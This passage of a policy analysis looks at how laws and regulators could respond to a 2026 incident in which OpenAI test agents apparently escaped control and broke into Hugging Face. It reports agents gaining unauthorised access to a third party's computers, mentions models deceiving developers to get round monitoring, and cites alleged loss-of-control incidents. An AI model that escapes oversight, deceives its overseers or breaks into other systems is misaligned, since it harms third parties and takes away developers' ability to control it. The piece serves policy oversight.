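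The other possible ground for a report is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion might not apply, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the agents' behaviour met the rest of the definition. To learn of such incidents, a legislature could require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another company's computers, even if no one is hurt.

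### California's lawsuit and the enforcement record

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Both are general laws that apply regardless of training compute or revenue, so the state could use them against a ten-person company. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices.

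OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply is a fair argument for rules that cover the whole industry, but a weaker defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have planned for a danger that every laboratory has identified.

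The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes in how the company works. These demands could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

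California began its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, OpenAI reported about three times as many incidents under a legal demand as it had voluntarily. The court hasn't yet tested the allegation, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident.

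Other states have also applied pressure. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that want answers about the incident.

SB 53 has less of a public record. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI denied it. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first annual summary, with companies' names removed, isn't due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether developers are reporting what they should.

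### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

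Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model, but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

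Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. It could also encourage developers to keep their strongest models for internal use. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that agents were escaping, and they would help supply the information that Kwon and Casper worry is missing. They would need enough expertise and independence to challenge the staff they worked beside. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule closely fits the incident, because the agents harmed a third party in a way that OpenAI says it didn't intend.

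Under all three, Congress would expressly authorize the government to block models. In June, the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A comprehensive AI bill had not passed by mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

### Registering models and agents

Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models that would work even if legislators couldn't agree on safety standards. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. A model wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered, but a developer that gave false or incomplete information would face penalties.

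Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work. The government could then suspend a registration to stop most commercial use quickly, without contacting each customer. A suspension would affect careful and careless customers alike, as the June order on Anthropic's models did. It would also be less effective against internal use, because a developer running its own model has no outside customer to check the register.

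New York and Illinois will soon register large developers, but not their individual models. In New York, a developer's filing must list its owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of companies that have filed. Illinois's engrossed bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing.

Hadfield's second register would cover autonomous agents. A supplier that contracts with an agent may not know who is behind it or whom to sue. Each agent would therefore need a public, lasting identity linked to a responsible person or company. If legislators later let agents own property and be sued themselves, the register would record that too. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, and the government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules.

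The invoice firm's bank could then refuse instructions from an unregistered agent. A court could trace a bad payment to the firm even if the firm had deleted the copy of the agent that made it. But the register wouldn't show whether the clerk had approved the payment unless it also recorded the permission setting, which the firm can change in seconds. The register also wouldn't have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they weren't trying to do business with anyone who would have checked it.
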